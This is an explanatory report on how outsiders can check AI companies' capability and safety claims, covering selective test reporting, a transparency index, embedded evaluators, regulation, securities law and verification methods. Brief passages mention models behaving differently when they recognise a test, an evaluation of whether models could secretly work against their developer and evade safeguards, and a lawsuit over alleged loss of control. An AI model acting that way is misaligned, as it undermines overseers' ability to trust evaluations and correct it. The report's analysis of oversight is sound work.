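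When a company doesn't report all its test runs, including failed ones, its results can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will usually score between 40% and 60%. If the company runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, the reported score will average about 58%. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, also have this selection problem: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

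Without the test settings, a reader may credit a model with a gain that came from its harness, as could have happened with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

When a company does not release its best model, outsiders may underestimate the pace of progress if that model is far ahead of the company's products, or overestimate it if the company describes only the model's successes. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

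### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much AI companies disclose. The team scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each "yes". The topics include where the company got its training data, how much computing it used and how it monitors customers' use.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three mainly sell to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The researchers suspect that the large developers in the middle want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

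The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost most of that gain in 2025. Some of the fall occurred because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which they had not scored before, the 2025 average would be 45.7, still well below 58.

Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly mean that a company made little effort to take part. The index also rewards disclosure regardless of its content, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are more capable than OpenAI's. The index is most useful for finding out which questions about a company have public answers.

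### Who checked GPT-6 Astra

The US government reviewed Astra before its release. OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give government testers early access to its models. Officials announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of AI models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but the signed version gives it 30, after industry objected. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, as companies prepared to hear the details, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework.

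According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes. His statement tells the public little, because he speaks for the company under review. It is unclear exactly what the government tested, or whether its reviewers may publish findings that a company dislikes. The June order was apparently a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, so the reviewers would have had no particular reason to ask whether Astra was AGI.

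ARC Prize tested a capability that OpenAI advertised. It had much less access than a government could demand, but it used its own test and could publish the results, including the score that OpenAI chose not to promote.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading closed developers, promised outside evaluators much deeper access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei committed on 12 September to letting evaluators examine Anthropic's safety practices permanently. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

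Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy.

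Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff now had employee-like access. Six of them have company computers, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories but can't veto publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

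Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the government, and banks can't choose them.

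OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Planned length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | four months | OpenAI can request redactions and decides which staff it may freely talk to |
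| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | not stated | narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with a possible eight more in 2027 | it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | not stated | it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

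Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that OpenAI had left a failed test out of a report, and OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen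 the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the access Von Arx describes is less than an employee would normally have.

Access also helps evaluators less when they have little time. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

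All four OpenAI assessments are about alignment and safeguards. Apollo, METR and Transluce will work with models or checkpoints that outsiders can't use, so they could in principle also test claims about intelligence, but OpenAI hasn't asked them to. The main exception among the embedded projects is METR's redacted review of research at Anthropic, which tested a claim about the pace of progress.

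### Auditors, regulators and new laws

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The six signatories agreed to monitor their models, appoint internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the results. The agreement has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

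Under the Accord, the outside auditor has to assess a company's controls, monitoring and detection. Since companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, an auditor might notice that a company measures them badly. But the auditor doesn't have to test the models or comment on what the company tells customers. The Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, so two companies could pass very different audits.

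The companies plan to develop shared standards, which would help. But plaintiffs have already filed antitrust lawsuits over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only once a model is on the market, so they don't cover a model that a company has described but not released. The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act or to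 investigate large-scale risks. An evaluation could involve measuring capabilities, but a false claim of AGI would not by itself be grounds for one.

Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. In October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but unqualified one. Both states' laws address safety rather than developers' claims about how intelligent their models are.

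On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the mandatory testing. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

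The fifth principle, which would let authorities block training or deployment, would require an official measurement of capability. None of the other arrangements requires one, except perhaps the EU's. The measurement would probably focus on dangerous abilities, so a regulator might certify that a model had crossed a limit for cyberattacks without judging whether it was AGI.

Critics have raised different objections to Amodei's proposal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could stop an uncooperative company from gaming them. Representative Casar argues slowing down isn't enough and still wants a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

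### What companies tell investors

Companies that need investors' money have a motive to exaggerate, but securities law discourages it. In the US, a company that sells shares may not make a false statement about an important fact, or leave out a fact if doing so would make its other statements misleading.

The law is strictest for a registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. If it contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over other statements, including those in private funding rounds, usually have to show that the company lied or was reckless. Listed companies get some legal protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

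The SEC has punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims about how they used AI. The SEC could compare what the firms said with what their software did.

A company takes less legal risk by announcing "We have reached AGI" or an "AGI era" than by publishing a precise false score. "We have reached AGI" is partly an opinion about what AGI means, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Courts also dismiss many lawsuits over vague boasts, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

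Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026 and appeared at Nasdaq for its share offering in November. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX used 38 pages for its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect.

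These warnings are weak evidence about what the models can do. Companies list unlikely risks because a warning can help them in court, and a warning about dangerously powerful AI may also make the product sound impressive. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research is more informative, because the company could face lawsuits if its records showed that it had already crossed the threshold.

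In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and reports Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. Investors in such a company would want evidence of rapid progress, so its managers have a strong reason to provide some.

Lawsuits can also produce evidence that voluntary arrangements don't. Once a case gets past its early stages, whoever is suing the company can usually demand documents and question staff under oath. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. If the case goes that far, the state's lawyers may see test records that OpenAI's chosen evaluators don't, though a judge could keep some of them secret.

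### When secrecy is justified

Companies have three main reasons for secrecy. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic told investors that foreign governments or its own employees might try to steal its technology. Publishing some safety findings, such as which questions about weapons get past the filters, would help people misuse the models. Publishing details of training and computing would help competitors.

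These reasons are strong for weights and training recipes but much weaker for the facts that readers need to judge a score. A rival might learn something about a company's budget from how many times it ran a test, but a terrorist would learn nothing useful. The same applies to the harness settings, the number of attempts and how the company recruited its human participants. Sometimes the two kinds of information overlap, as they did in METR's work at Anthropic.

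Secrecy can hurt the companies too. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Ways to check a closed model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, would have auditors state how much confidence their access justifies. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, each representing more confidence than the one below. For limited assurance, the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an API, with a small amount of non-public information. For moderate assurance, the next level, they spend months and get partial access to the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. They can also test the model with its safeguards removed.

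Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble moderate assurance in length and in some of the materials, but Apollo is studying a narrower question. Transluce's six weeks are closer to limited assurance. If companies also used these assurance levels for capability claims, a reader could tell whether an auditor had traced a score back to the training logs or only reproduced it through an API.

ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath try to avoid contamination by using hidden test sets. But a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could record the questions as they arrive. To prevent this, the evaluator can use new questions each time, or the two sides can use a sealed computer. The company loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and the computer outputs only the score, so neither side sees what the other loaded.

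The company could also publish a hash of the model's weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the hash, so evaluators who later get access to the file can recalculate it to confirm that they have the model the company announced. Evaluators could likewise publish a hash of their questions before the test, to prove that they didn't change any after seeing the answers.

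Registering a test in advance helps prevent selective reporting. Before running the test, the company would name the model, harness, budget, number of attempts and human comparison group, and promise to publish the result whatever it is. Medical researchers already do this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Researchers began registering their trials in advance around 2000, and only 2 of the next 25 reported such a benefit. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

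In mathematics, a company could publish its list of open problems before giving them to a model. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and a published list would have let readers see which ones it failed to solve. Registering tests in advance wouldn't suit every discovery, because researchers often find something they weren't looking for. A company could also practise in private and register only the tests it expected to pass. That would be much harder if the company first registered a hash of its model and an outside evaluator then wrote the questions.
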